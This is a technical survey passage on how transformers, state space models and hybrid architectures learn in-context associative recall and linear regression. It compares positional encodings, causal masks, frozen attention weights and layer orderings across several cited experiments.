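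The theorem alone does not distinguish retrieval from regression. It applies to any departure from uniform attention, including one based on content, because a head has little to match on when tokens are nearly identical. In-context regression on Gaussian inputs starts with tokens that differ widely, so the theorem's condition does not hold there. The measured gradients are more relevant to the difference between the tasks. In a NoPE model that receives separate tokens, they initially push only weakly towards a previous-token head, which regression on paired tokens does not need.

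## Training experiments with and without positional encodings

Garg and colleagues made in-context regression a standard test using a model with positional encodings, in the form of a learned vector for each position. They trained the model, a 12-layer member of the GPT-2 family with 9.5 million parameters, for 500,000 steps, giving each input and each output its own token. They divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, 20, so that always predicting zero scores about 1. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, where least squares makes no error, and 0.0006 with 40.

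Memorisation can't explain this accuracy. The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, and even the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well, although the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5. The network had therefore learned a general method for fitting linear functions, but the experiment doesn't show whether the position vectors contributed.

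### Four or more layers, separate tokens

In an appendix to their comparison of thirteen architectures, Lee and colleagues compare Transformers that differ only in positional encoding (sinusoidal, learned, rotary, ALiBi or none). Training prompts contain 32 examples of two tokens each. The networks have an embedding width of 64 and 4, 8 or 12 layers, and train for 100,000 steps. They all keep the causal mask.

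On prompts of the training length, the choice of encoding made almost no difference to associative recall. All five versions averaged 0.91 accuracy on the last key with a vocabulary of 30 tokens, and 0.99 with 20. The NoPE models had learned to retrieve from separate tokens, which a single layer without positional encoding provably cannot do.

In 20-dimensional regression, the NoPE runs did slightly worse on average than the runs with positional encodings. Their average error was 1.09, while the sinusoidal, learned and rotary runs averaged between 0.37 and 0.50. Always predicting zero gives an error of about 20, because Lee and colleagues don't divide the error by the dimension. The best NoPE run reached an error of 0.01, the same as the best sinusoidal and rotary runs. In 10 dimensions, the average error was 0.09 without an encoding and 0.02 with one.

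Lee and colleagues describe these results as nearly identical, which is fair on a scale that runs to 20. But at this length, dropping positional encodings visibly hurts only regression, the task that isn't supposed to need them. The best runs tie, so the likely cause is that NoPE training is less reliable, or slower, under some settings. The averages combine several depths and learning rates, so they don't show which.

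### Why a perfect recall model scores below 1

With a vocabulary of 40 tokens, the NoPE runs averaged 0.79 on recall. That looks like a partial failure, but no model could have done much better. Lee and colleagues pair up the vocabulary at random, which gives 20 pairs, and then draw each key at random with replacement. The queried key may never have come up before. After 31 examples, the chance that it has is

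$$1-\Big(\frac{19}{20}\Big)^{31}\approx 0.80 .$$

If the key is new, a model can do no better than guess among the tokens that have not yet appeared. With correct guesses included, the ceiling is about 0.83. The ceilings below are derived from the sampling rule, not taken from the paper.

| Vocabulary | Chance that the queried key has appeared | Best possible accuracy | NoPE, average run | NoPE, best run |
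|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 30 tokens | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 40 tokens | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The lower scores earlier in the prompt have the same explanation. At the 16th example with 40 tokens, the key has appeared before with probability 0.54, and the NoPE runs averaged 0.55. A low recall score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was in the prompt.

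### Prompts longer than those in training

Lee and colleagues also tested their networks on prompts of up to 1,024 examples, 32 times the training length. These are the average recall accuracies with 30 tokens:

| Encoding | 32nd example | 64th | 128th | 256th | 1,024th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Learned | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
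| Rotary | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| ALiBi | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Accuracy in the top two rows rises at first because nearly every key has appeared by the 64th example. After that, the NoPE models stay the most accurate. With 40 tokens, they still averaged 0.72 at the 1,024th example, compared with 0.43 for sinusoidal and 0.29 for learned encodings.

This test is less demanding than it sounds because it uses only 15 or 20 keys. Almost every key first appears near the start of the prompt, so a model can answer a very late query from an early pair. The causal mask also gives the most information about order there, because each extra token changes a running average most near the start. The test doesn't show that a NoPE model could pair two tokens that occur only once, a thousand examples into the prompt.

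Individual runs also varied a lot. With 20 tokens, the NoPE run with the best validation score at the training length fell to 0.54 at the 1,024th example, below the NoPE average of 0.88.

On regression, NoPE models again did better than the others on long prompts, but they still did badly. In 20 dimensions, the best NoPE run's error rose from 0.34 at the 64th example to 16.5 at the 1,024th, where the best runs with encodings had errors between 29 and 247. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 20, so even the best NoPE run was only slightly better than that there. Long prompts may hurt regression more than recall because regression pools many examples, and so depends on how the network weights a much larger number of them, while recall needs only one good match however long the prompt is.

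The ranking changed when Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on language modelling, training eight-layer models of about 33 million parameters on short children's stories. ALiBi gave the lowest validation loss, followed by rotary encoding, and the model without positional encoding had the highest. In their recall and regression tasks, order matters only for matching each input with the token after it, but in a story word order matters in many other ways.

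### Paired tokens

In another appendix, Lee and colleagues put each input and its output into one token, either by joining the two embeddings end to end or by adding them. They compare these two methods, and they compare networks with and without learned position vectors and with and without a causal mask. They do 768 training runs of 50,000 steps each, with eight runs for every combination of task, difficulty and design. The networks make a single prediction, after 31 examples.

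These are the best runs for pairs joined end to end:

| Causal mask | Position vectors | Recall accuracy, 40 tokens | Regression error, 20 dimensions | Regression error, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.820 | 0.000 | 0.138 |
| No | Yes | 0.820 | 0.000 | 0.165 |
| Yes | No | 0.822 | 0.003 | 3.166 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.817 | 0.002 | 5.038 |

The networks in the top row have no information about order, yet they reach the ceiling on recall and solve regression in 20 dimensions, as one would expect from the formula the two tasks share on paired tokens. Retrieval in itself therefore doesn't require positional information.

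Removing the position vectors did not worsen the results in either task. The drop from 5.0 to 3.2 in the masked networks is weak evidence that removal helps, because each figure is the best of only eight runs and the averages are much closer, at 7.0 and 6.4.

The causal mask mattered more than positional encodings. In 30 dimensions, where 31 examples are barely enough to determine the function, networks without the mask did far better. The mask prevents early examples from using later ones, which leaves more of the computation to the last few tokens. A model without positional encodings (NoPE) needs the mask to provide order when inputs and outputs are separate tokens, but the mask can hurt performance when each input shares a token with its output.

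Adding the embeddings instead of joining them had no effect on recall but hurt regression badly. Even in five dimensions, where the joined pairs gave an error of zero, the best runs with added pairs had errors between 0.72 and 0.75. Lee and colleagues suspect that attention heads can distinguish inputs from outputs more easily if the two start in separate subspaces.

Adding the embeddings may also have destroyed information. If the same linear map embeds the inputs and the zero-padded outputs, the sum is the embedding of $x$ with $y$ added to its first coordinate. The example (1, 0) → 2 then produces the same token as (3, 0) → 0, and no later layer can distinguish them. Recall avoids this problem because the sum of two word vectors still identifies the pair, and the query identifies the key. If so, the regression failure has nothing to do with position or with how hard regression is to learn.

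The finding that position vectors made no difference has one exception, a task that asks for the label of a handwritten character, with labelled characters in the prompt. When 90% of training prompts contained other examples of the queried character, the masked networks averaged 0.84 without position vectors and 0.91 with them. The best runs with and without them were again level, at about 0.94. In this task a network can also memorise labels during training instead of reading them from the prompt, and the averages may reflect how often each design did so.

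### When reading the examples in order does harm

A comparison on a different kind of regression also favours treating examples as an unordered set. In *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models*, Hassan, Loka and colleagues (2025) draw functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is often used to generate smooth curves. Their network is given some points on a curve and predicts others, along with its uncertainty. Each observed point is one token, so the format is paired, and attention among these points is unmasked and ignores their order.

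Hassan and colleagues replaced this network with a plain decoder, which reads the same points as a fixed sequence. The decoder did substantially worse for every number of observed points they tried. They conclude that it is critical to process at least part of the context without regard to order. But because the comparison changes the whole design, it cannot separate the effect of the mask from that of any positional signal. Lee and colleagues did separate the two, and their results suggest that the mask could be responsible for much of the drop in performance.

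Hassan and colleagues also tested position vectors separately. Their network stores its latest predictions in a buffer, which it reads through a causal mask so that later predictions can take account of earlier ones. Removing the position vectors from this buffer did not change the average log density, their measure of accuracy, which stayed at 2.51 with a standard error of 0.02. They relate this to the finding that causal models can infer positions from the mask. A simpler explanation is that the network did not need positions, because each stored prediction contains both its $x$ and its $y$, and a point on a curve is equally informative anywhere in the buffer.

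### One and two layers

The networks that learned recall from separate tokens had at least four layers. Xing and colleagues studied regression in the same format using networks with only one or two layers. Their inputs had 5 dimensions, their prompts held 30 examples, and they trained the networks for 50,000 to 500,000 steps, until the results stopped changing.

A NoPE model with two layers and a causal mask learned the task. If either the second layer or the mask was missing, the model did little better than always predicting zero.

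The two-layer network without a mask still failed when given positional encodings, which is surprising because explicit weights exist that would let such a network match inputs with outputs. The training objective may be the reason. The network is trained to predict every $y_i$ at the token for $x_i$, and without a mask it can see the answer in the next token. Copying that token satisfies 30 of the 31 terms in the loss but does not help with the final query, whose answer is not in the prompt. The mask may therefore have been essential partly because it hides the answers, not only because it provides information about order.

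Xing and colleagues also looked at how the two-layer NoPE model worked. In its first layer, each token attended almost equally to every token it could see. In its second, the high weights often fell on tokens that held outputs. When they fixed the first layer's attention to be exactly uniform and trained everything else, the error hardly changed. The first layer of their hand-built construction also uses uniform attention, so the trained network's advantage over that construction must come from weights other than the first layer's queries and keys.

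Adding learned position vectors to the masked two-layer network greatly reduced its error. The first layer then put most of its attention weight on tokens that held inputs, especially recent ones, so the outputs mixed less with the wrong inputs. Xing and colleagues trained until the results settled, so slow learning alone is unlikely to explain why the model without positional encodings did so much worse. Sinusoidal encodings also helped, but poorly chosen wavelengths sometimes made them worse than no encoding.

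Wibisono and Wang compare one-layer and five-layer Transformers on a task closer to retrieval, in which the model repeats the first token of a three-token prompt, as in "a b c a". The vocabulary has 20 tokens, and the embeddings have only 10 dimensions. With learned or sinusoidal positional encodings, both models scored 1. Without positional encodings, the one-layer model scored 0.30 and the five-layer model scored 0.89.

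A one-layer NoPE model can score at most about 0.5, so something else must also have gone wrong to produce the score of 0.30, either in training or because the embeddings were so small. The five-layer model also scored below what is possible, since two layers of plain averaging can represent a perfect solution.

Other experiments by Wibisono and Wang show that a positional encoding doesn't guarantee success. They trained one-layer networks on sequences such as "a b a c d c", in which every third token repeats the one two places before it, and tested them on new combinations of tokens. Using 100-dimensional embeddings, the networks scored 1.00 with learned encodings, 0.96 with sinusoidal encodings and only 0.48 with rotary encodings.

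Depth can also matter when a network has positional encodings. In another version of the task, half the sequences repeated the first token of each group and half repeated the second, so the network had to infer the rule from the prompt. With learned positional encodings and 100-dimensional embeddings, a one-layer network was right about half the time, while a five-layer network scored 0.97 and 0.98 on the two rules. So when a deeper network does better, the extra layers may be doing something other than recovering order.

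### Familiar pairs and unfamiliar tokens

To test their theorem about fixed word pairs, Wibisono and Wang trained a continuous bag-of-words model, which has no attention or positional information, on eight-word sentences. They then tested it on completing a fourth pair after three example pairs. The model scored 1 when half the training sentences contained two pairs and the other half contained none. It still scored 1 when they broke up half of the pairs by replacing one word in each with a filler word.

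The result depended heavily on the mix of sentences. When every sentence contained exactly one pair, accuracy was 0, although the paper's theorem predicts success in that case with a squared-error loss. The paper attributes the difference to the experiment's cross-entropy loss.

The next experiment compared the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, with a five-layer Transformer on an artificial corpus about countries. A country's capital could appear anywhere in the sentence relative to the country, so order carried no information about it, while the three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country. With three examples in the prompt, the bag-of-words model named the right capital 78% of the time, compared with 34% for the Transformer. For codes, the Transformer was right 78% of the time and the bag-of-words model 59%.

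A model can store these capitals and codes in its weights, so the results are weak evidence of whether a network without positional encodings can learn associative recall.

In the "a b c a" experiment above, every token came first in some training sequence. Wibisono and Wang also ran a version in which the tokens that came first in the test sequences had never come first in training. Because the first token is also the answer, the networks had never seen the test answers as correct completions. Every network scored 0, regardless of its depth or whether it had a positional encoding, so positional information alone does not teach a network to copy whatever token it is given.

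### Which conditions moved the results

Token format has the clearest effect. Networks with no information about order reached the ceiling on recall with paired tokens, but a single layer without positional encoding can't do the task with separate tokens. However, Lee and colleagues changed the length of training and the number of predictions per prompt along with the format between their two appendices, so their figures are not a controlled comparison of the two formats. They also didn't train a one- or two-layer network on recall in either format.

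NoPE models with 4 to 12 layers learned recall from separate tokens. A two-layer NoPE model can represent a solution, but none of these experiments shows whether it would learn one in training. Xing and colleagues used two layers only for regression, while Wibisono and Wang tested models with one layer and five layers, but none in between, on three-token prompts. Yang and colleagues also report recall failures in networks whose positional bias was gated to zero throughout training.

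The role of training length is even less clear. Xing and colleagues found that positional encodings speed up learning considerably, so the NoPE runs of Lee and colleagues, which were weaker on average, may just have needed more training. Testing this would require training the same shallow network on recall for several different lengths of time, with and without an encoding, to see whether the difference disappears.

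The evidence for the effect of unfamiliar tokens comes from one very short task. In the recall experiments, every token serves as both a key and a value during training, so those networks never had to copy a token they had not copied before. None of these experiments isolated Markov induction.

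## Training experiments that freeze or replace other parts of the model

A network can have all the positional information it needs and still fail at retrieval. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) show this with four versions of a causal Transformer. In three of them, some part keeps its random initial values throughout training.

| Model | What stays random | Retrieval | k-hop induction |
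|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 100% | 99.99% |
| Frozen-MLP | Feed-forward layers | 100% | 99.89% |
| Frozen-QK | Query and key matrices | 97.01% | 96.73% |
| MixiT | The whole attention pattern | 11.24% | 48.58% |

MixiT has no queries or keys. It mixes tokens using random weights that don't depend on the input and stay fixed while the other weights are trained. The other three models use rotary encoding, but this acts on queries and keys, so MixiT uses learned position vectors instead.

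The retrieval task is associative recall from separate tokens, with 1 to 30 pairs, each number equally likely. MixiT did no better than picking a random value from the prompt, which would be right about 13% of the time (the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/30).

The k-hop task repeats Markov induction up to 16 times. In "a d c a d a", the last "a" leads back to the previous "a", which is followed by "d". That "d" leads back to an earlier "d", which is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". MixiT's score of 48.58% is hard to interpret because chance accuracy depends on alphabet size and the test set has only 100 sequences.

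MixiT matched or slightly outperformed the standard model on three other tasks. It scored 100% on adding two ten-digit numbers (the standard model scored 98.58%), 100% on addition modulo 599 (also 100%), and 96.17% on deciding whether a string of 40 brackets is balanced (95.80%). In ten-digit addition, corresponding digits are in the same positions in every prompt, so a fixed mixture can combine them and the feed-forward layers can learn the arithmetic. Retrieval differs because the position of the right value changes with the query.

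MixiT can also memorise key-value pairs that stay the same throughout training, and all the models tested scored 100% on one such task. A harder version had 262,144 pairs and less room to store them. The standard model learned them all, Frozen-QK learned 69%, MixiT 67% and Frozen-MLP only 19%. (The paper's prose swaps the results of Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK, but the parameter counts in its table confirm this order.) Frozen-MLP retrieves new pairs from the prompt perfectly but is poor at storing fixed pairs in its weights, while MixiT is poor at retrieval but better at storage. Frozen-MLP has about half as many trainable weights as MixiT, but it also stored less per weight, 1.13 bits compared with 2.18.

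### Frozen weights can still produce selective attention

Frozen-QK succeeds at retrieval because attention scores depend on more than the query and key matrices. Leaving out the rotary encoding, the score between tokens $t$ and $i$ is

$$s_{t,i}=\frac{h_t^\top M h_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad M=W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Freezing the two matrices fixes $M$, but the scores still depend on the prompt. Training can also change them by changing the vectors $h_t$ and $h_i$ through the embeddings, the value matrices and the feed-forward layers.

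A short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how an induction head could form this way. Suppose the first layer marks each token with the identity of the one before it, and the value matrices learn to write the mark for "b" as $M^\top e_b$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of "b". When the prompt ends in "b", the score for the token that carries this mark is proportional to

$$e_b^\top M M^\top e_b=\|M^\top e_b\|^2 ,$$

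which is positive. A mark left by "c" gives $(M^\top e_b)\cdot(M^\top e_c)$ instead, which is close to zero for most pairs of tokens if the head has many dimensions. Random query and key weights are good enough because the rest of the network adapts to them.

Dong and colleagues show such a circuit in a trained Frozen-QK model. In the first layer, each token attends to the previous one, and in the second, the query attends to the correct value. Their retrieval networks are 1,024 dimensions wide, and a narrower network would have more interference between marks. Even at that width, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as they added pairs.

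They also state a theorem that a single layer with frozen query and key weights can approximate any continuous causal function. The theorem can hold only if the inputs contain positional information, because otherwise the layer ignores the order of the earlier tokens.

Comparing Frozen-QK with MixiT shows that a model can perform retrieval without learned query and key weights, but does much worse when its attention cannot depend on content. The two models also use different positional encodings, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points, since learned position vectors were enough for recall in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

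### What a fixed attention pattern could compute

Dong and colleagues did not test in-context linear regression, but there is reason to think a fixed attention pattern would hurt performance less on this task. When each $x_i$ shares a token with its $y_i$, the feed-forward layer at that token can compute the products $y_ix_i$ and $x_ix_i^\top$. Attention that weights every example equally can then average them, and later layers can compute the prediction at the query token. None of these steps requires selective attention. Xing and colleagues found that uniform attention in the first layer barely affected regression, which is consistent with this account, although the second layer of their model could still attend selectively.

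The same method would work for recall in principle. For each token, the model would compute the product of the key and value, both written as one-hot vectors, and the average of these products would be a complete lookup table. But Dong and colleagues use about 129 possible keys and 127 possible values, so the table would have more than 16,000 entries, compared with the 230 numbers needed for regression in 20 dimensions. A 1,024-dimensional token vector could not hold this table without compression.

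Selective attention avoids the problem because the query determines what it fetches. Without selective attention, the network must summarise the prompt in a form that works for any query.

### The limits of a fixed-size memory

Recurrent networks have the same problem, because the state they carry from token to token has a fixed size. State space models, the best known of which is Mamba, are modern recurrent networks that are faster to train. A Transformer instead keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the prompt.

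Suppose each of $K$ known keys can have any of $V$ values, which makes $V^K$ possible tables. A state of $B$ bits can distinguish at most $2^B$ of them. If two tables lead to the same state, the network gives the same answers for both, and at least one answer is wrong. Perfect recall therefore requires

$$B\ge K\log_2 V .$$

With 128 possible values, 100 pairs need 700 bits and 1,000 pairs need 7,000.

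In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues extend this kind of argument to multi-layer networks and to networks that sometimes make mistakes. They prove that a stack of state space layers is equivalent to a single layer with all their states combined, so depth helps only by adding memory. In one of their recall tasks, binary digits scattered through the prompt spell out the queried word. On this task, a pure state space model that is right 90% of the time needs a state of at least order $W\log W$ bits, where $W$ is the number of possible words.

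For regression, a network can update two sums as it reads each example:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+x_tx_t^\top,\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+y_tx_t .$$

These are the two sums in the least-squares formula, so the network needs nothing else from the examples. $A_t$ is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix and $b_t$ is a vector of length $d$. In 20 dimensions, $A_t$ has 210 distinct entries and $b_t$ has 20, which gives the 230 numbers mentioned above. The space the sums take up doesn't grow with the number of examples, apart from any extra digits needed for precision.

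Recall can also store its key-value pairs in a matrix, $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, which returns each value exactly if the keys are orthonormal. But a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ orthonormal keys, and beyond that number the stored values interfere with each other. Adding regression examples doesn't cause this problem because they all describe the same $d$ unknown weights, whereas every new key adds an unknown value. Recall over a small fixed set of keys therefore needs no more memory than regression, however long the prompt is.

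### Thirteen architectures on recall and regression

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues test thirteen architectures on both tasks, including recurrent networks, convolutional networks, state space models and two Transformers. They trained each architecture at least 27 times for every task and level of difficulty. The table gives results for ten of the architectures after 31 examples.

| Architecture | Recall, 40 tokens, best run | Recall, 40 tokens, average | Regression error, 20 dimensions, best run |
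|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.40 | 0.11 | 8.08 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.16 | 4.39 |
| GRU | 0.71 | 0.24 | 4.94 |
| S4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 5.23 |
| RWKV | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.44 |
| H3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Hyena | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| RetNet | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Mamba | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 (Transformer) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

As before, the ceiling on recall is about 0.83, and always predicting zero in regression gives an error of about 20.

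The best runs of RWKV, H3 and Hyena were close to the ceiling on recall but still made clear errors in regression, so retrieval does not appear to be the harder task. Memory requirements help explain this. Forty tokens can form about $3\times10^{23}$ different sets of 20 pairs, so 79 bits are enough to record the whole table. Storing the regression sums takes far more memory, although a network can use less if it only approximates the answer.

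An LSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 0.74 on recall in its best run but averaged only 0.16. In five-dimensional regression, its best run had zero error and its average error was 1.36, while Mamba and RetNet averaged zero. Memory can't explain the gap between best and average runs, because every run of an architecture has the same limits for a given size. The LSTM can represent good solutions to both tasks, but training seldom finds them.

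Results on long prompts give the memory argument some further support. With 20 tokens, the best LSTM run was right 99% of the time at the 1,024th example, far beyond the training length, while the best Llama 2 run fell to 5%. A longer prompt adds no new pairs in this test, so the LSTM's fixed state need not overflow. This advantage is not general, however, since the best LSTM run with 40 tokens fell to 24%.

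### Where networks store the pairing

The architectures differ more in a test with a much larger vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) train two-layer networks on recall with 32 pairs and 8,192 possible tokens. At the largest width, the average probability given to the right answer was 100% for the Transformer, 90% for Mamba, 30% for Hyena and 1% for H3. Hyena and H3 had both scored almost perfectly in Lee and colleagues' test. The two experiments differ in more than vocabulary, because Arora and colleagues also used a fixed set of about 100,000 training prompts.

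To find out how the successful networks worked, they ran each one on a prompt in which they had replaced the relevant key with another token. They then took the internal vector at one token from the original run, just before the second layer, and put it into the corrupted run. If this repairs the answer, the vector contains the missing information. These are the average probabilities of the right answer, in percent, at width 256:

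| Architecture | Original prompt | Key replaced | Vector restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the Transformer, the first layer stored the key at the value's token, as in the standard induction circuit. Based, which combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, did the same. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer was already at the query token before the second layer, so the first layer did the whole retrieval.

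Mamba still has to pair keys with values inside that layer. Before updating its state, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which mixes a token with the three before it using weights that don't depend on content. This is an architectural prior in favour of nearby tokens. Recall failed when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or shortened it to one token, but a length of two, which includes the previous token, was enough. Further interventions showed that the first layer's convolution carried the key to the token after the value in nine of the ten successful Mamba networks.

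Mamba's convolution was essential in the first task but largely dispensable in a second retrieval task, which used sentences from an artificial grammar. Related tokens in these sentences need not be next to each other, just as "John" and "chicken" are related in both "John had chicken" and "John decided to have chicken". Mamba learned this task almost as well without its convolution, and at width 256 it still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Without the convolution, it stored the pairing in the first layer and retrieved it in the second, as a Transformer does. Some related pairs are more common than others in this grammar, so part of that score may come from memorisation.

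### Combining attention with a fixed-size state

Many recent language models are hybrids that alternate attention layers with state space layers. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compares hybrids with pure models of about 150 million parameters each. One task is to find a given pair of tokens in a string of up to 100 tokens and output the three tokens that follow the pair.

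Hybrids needed about a tenth as many training examples as pure state space models, and Transformers with rotary encoding fell in between. A larger state helped Mamba, but not enough to match the Transformer. Mamba also generalized better to strings longer than those in training when the query came at the start. It could then discard everything that didn't match the query instead of storing the whole string.

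Transformers without positional encoding learned this task as slowly as the state space models, but Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained every model to perfect accuracy before testing it on longer strings. In a second task, the model had to output the position of a given token in a sequence of 200. A Transformer with rotary encoding needed about 7 million examples and one without positional encoding needed about 12 million, while the pure state space models did not learn the task within the budget of 20 million. The lack of positional encoding therefore slowed the learning of retrieval in these fairly large networks but did not prevent it.

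The best order of layers depends on what the state must store. In Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues' selective copying task, the most recent number in the prompt gives the distance back to the token the model must copy. A state space layer can keep track of that number, and an attention layer after it can fetch the token. Hybrids in this order reached perfect accuracy with about 2,000 parameters, while pure models reached about 90% with six times as many. Hybrids with the attention layer first were no better than pure models.

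*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case. In its segmented retrieval task, the model must do a lookup at each boundary between segments and carry the latest relevant result to the end of the prompt. Attention can do the lookup within a short window, so the state space layers need to store only one token. Under a fixed memory budget, every four-layer network with an attention layer somewhere before a state space layer scored 100% in all three runs. The best run of a pure Transformer scored 87%, and the best run of a pure state space model scored 12.5%.

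The same paper examines eight-layer networks on associative recall with two-token keys. The researchers trained a linear classifier after each layer to predict the answer from the last token's vector. In every architecture tested, the classifier's accuracy rose markedly at the first attention layer. In some hybrids with many state space layers in a row, accuracy also rose slowly across those layers, perhaps because the state space layers brought in pairs from outside the attention window. These results are weaker evidence than Arora and colleagues' interventions, because a classifier can find information in a vector even if later layers don't use it.

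## Tasks that combine regression with retrieval, and tests that tell the two apart

Some tasks need both retrieval and regression. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a task in which a small Transformer must use a label to find the right data in its prompt, then work out a linear rule from those data and apply it.

### Recalling a system and continuing it

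The data come from linear dynamical systems. Each system has its own random 5×5 orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates or reflects a five-dimensional state to produce the next one:

$$x_{i+1}=Ux_i .$$

There is no noise, so six successive states determine the matrix:

$$U=\begin{bmatrix}x_1&x_2&x_3&x_4&x_5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_0&x_1&x_2&x_3&x_4\end{bmatrix}^{-1}.$$

Estimating $U$ is a regression problem, but its input-output pairs overlap because every state is both the output of one step and the input to the next. The pairs in Markov induction overlap in the same way.

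A training prompt interleaves pieces of several sequences, and label tokens mark where each piece begins and ends. With round brackets for one system and curly brackets for another, a short prompt might be

( x₀ x₁ x₂ ) { z₀ z₁ z₂ } ( → x₃

The second opening round bracket means the first system resumes where it stopped. The network must find the earlier piece with the same label, take its last state and apply that system's matrix. It cannot copy the answer because $x_3$ has not appeared yet. Three states are too few to determine $U$, so the test prompts contain longer pieces. Daniels and colleagues assign the labels to systems at random for every prompt, so the network cannot store in its weights which label belongs to which system.

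The main network has 12 layers and 2.4 million parameters. The test prompts contain ten states from each of up to 19 systems, then repeat one system's label and continue with more of its states. Always predicting zero would give a squared error of about 1.

The network learned the abilities it needed at very different times. It improved gradually at fitting the first system in a prompt. After about 2 million training prompts, it began to fit each new system afresh. It learned to predict the first state after a repeated label much later and more suddenly. Its error on that state began to fall after about 15 million prompts if the test prompt contained one system, and after about 25 million if it contained five. It learned to predict the second state after the label earlier than the first, and with two systems its error on the second state was already about 0.02 after 20 million prompts.

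The network needs the label to predict the first state, because nothing else shows which system comes next. Once that state has appeared, the network can test whether it equals $U_1x_9$ or $U_2z_9$ and apply the same matrix again to predict the second state, without using the label. This could explain why the network learned to predict the second state first, even though the label identifies the system in both cases.

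### Changing the labels

Daniels and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the final label in the test prompts with that of another system in the same prompt. With this change, the error on the first state rose sharply late in training instead of falling, while the errors on later states hardly changed. The model therefore relied on the label for its first prediction and on the states themselves for later ones.

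Another test used sequences chosen so that every system in the prompt would reach the same state just after the final label. The label still identified which system had resumed, but that state no longer did. With two systems, the error on the second state was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 on ordinary prompts. The network did worse than if it had averaged the two possible continuations, which would have given an error of about 0.5 (a calculation made here). The third prediction was also poor, although the second state had by then revealed the system. Sequences that coincide like this almost never occur in training, so some of the error may arise because they are unfamiliar.

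The later predictions still depended partly on labels. When the final label was new but the states continued a familiar system, the second and third predictions stayed accurate until training reached about 30 million prompts. Their errors then rose abruptly, as if the network were treating the system as new. When a familiar label was followed by a new system, the network started afresh about as well as it did with a correct label.

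They also used edge pruning to look for the internal connections that each prediction depends on. This method removes as many connections as it can while keeping the error low.

| Connections kept | Error on first state | Error on second state |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200 selected for the first state | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40 selected for the second state | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two selected sets have no connections in common, and each does badly at the other's prediction. This is good evidence that the network uses largely separate mechanisms for the two predictions, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms share nothing. Each pruned network makes about five times the error of the full one, so pruning also removed connections that helped. The search used a single arrangement of five systems and a network from an earlier training run.

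This comparison separates two ways of identifying the system, by label or by state, but both predictions also involve regression. A simpler version of the task removes the regression by making every state in a sequence identical. With 19 systems in the prompt, the error was about 0.01 on the first state after the label and about 0.0001 on later states. Retrieval by label was therefore still harder, even when the network only had to copy.

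Daniels and colleagues did not vary the positional encoding, so their experiments don't show which mechanism could develop without it. Removing it would probably affect both, because estimating $U$ requires information about which state follows which.

### Selecting one token without using order

Retrieval does not always depend on order. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, study a task in which only one token in a sequence of $L$ tokens matters, and its location $J$ changes from sequence to sequence. The answer is a linear function of that token plus noise:

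$$y=x_J\cdot v^*+\xi .$$

The informative token has mean $\sqrt{d/2}\,k^*$, while the others have mean zero. The vectors $k^*$ and $v^*$ have length 1, are perpendicular and stay the same in every sequence. A network can therefore learn both in its weights and only has to find the informative token's location in each new prompt. In in-context linear regression, by contrast, the linear function changes with every prompt.

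One attention head can solve the task by using $k$ to select a token and $v$ to compute the answer:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{L}a_i\,(x_i\cdot v),\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\lambda x_i\cdot k}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda x_j\cdot k}} .$$

In 400 dimensions, the informative token's product with $k^*$ averages about 14, while the other tokens' products average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A sharp softmax therefore puts almost all its weight on the informative token. The formula doesn't use token positions, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the prediction.

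Marion and colleagues compare attention with a linear predictor that has separate coefficients for every place in the sequence. This predictor has complete information about order but cannot change its coefficients to suit the prompt. If every location is equally likely and there is no noise, its error is

$$\gamma^2-\frac{\gamma^4}{\gamma^2+L-1},$$

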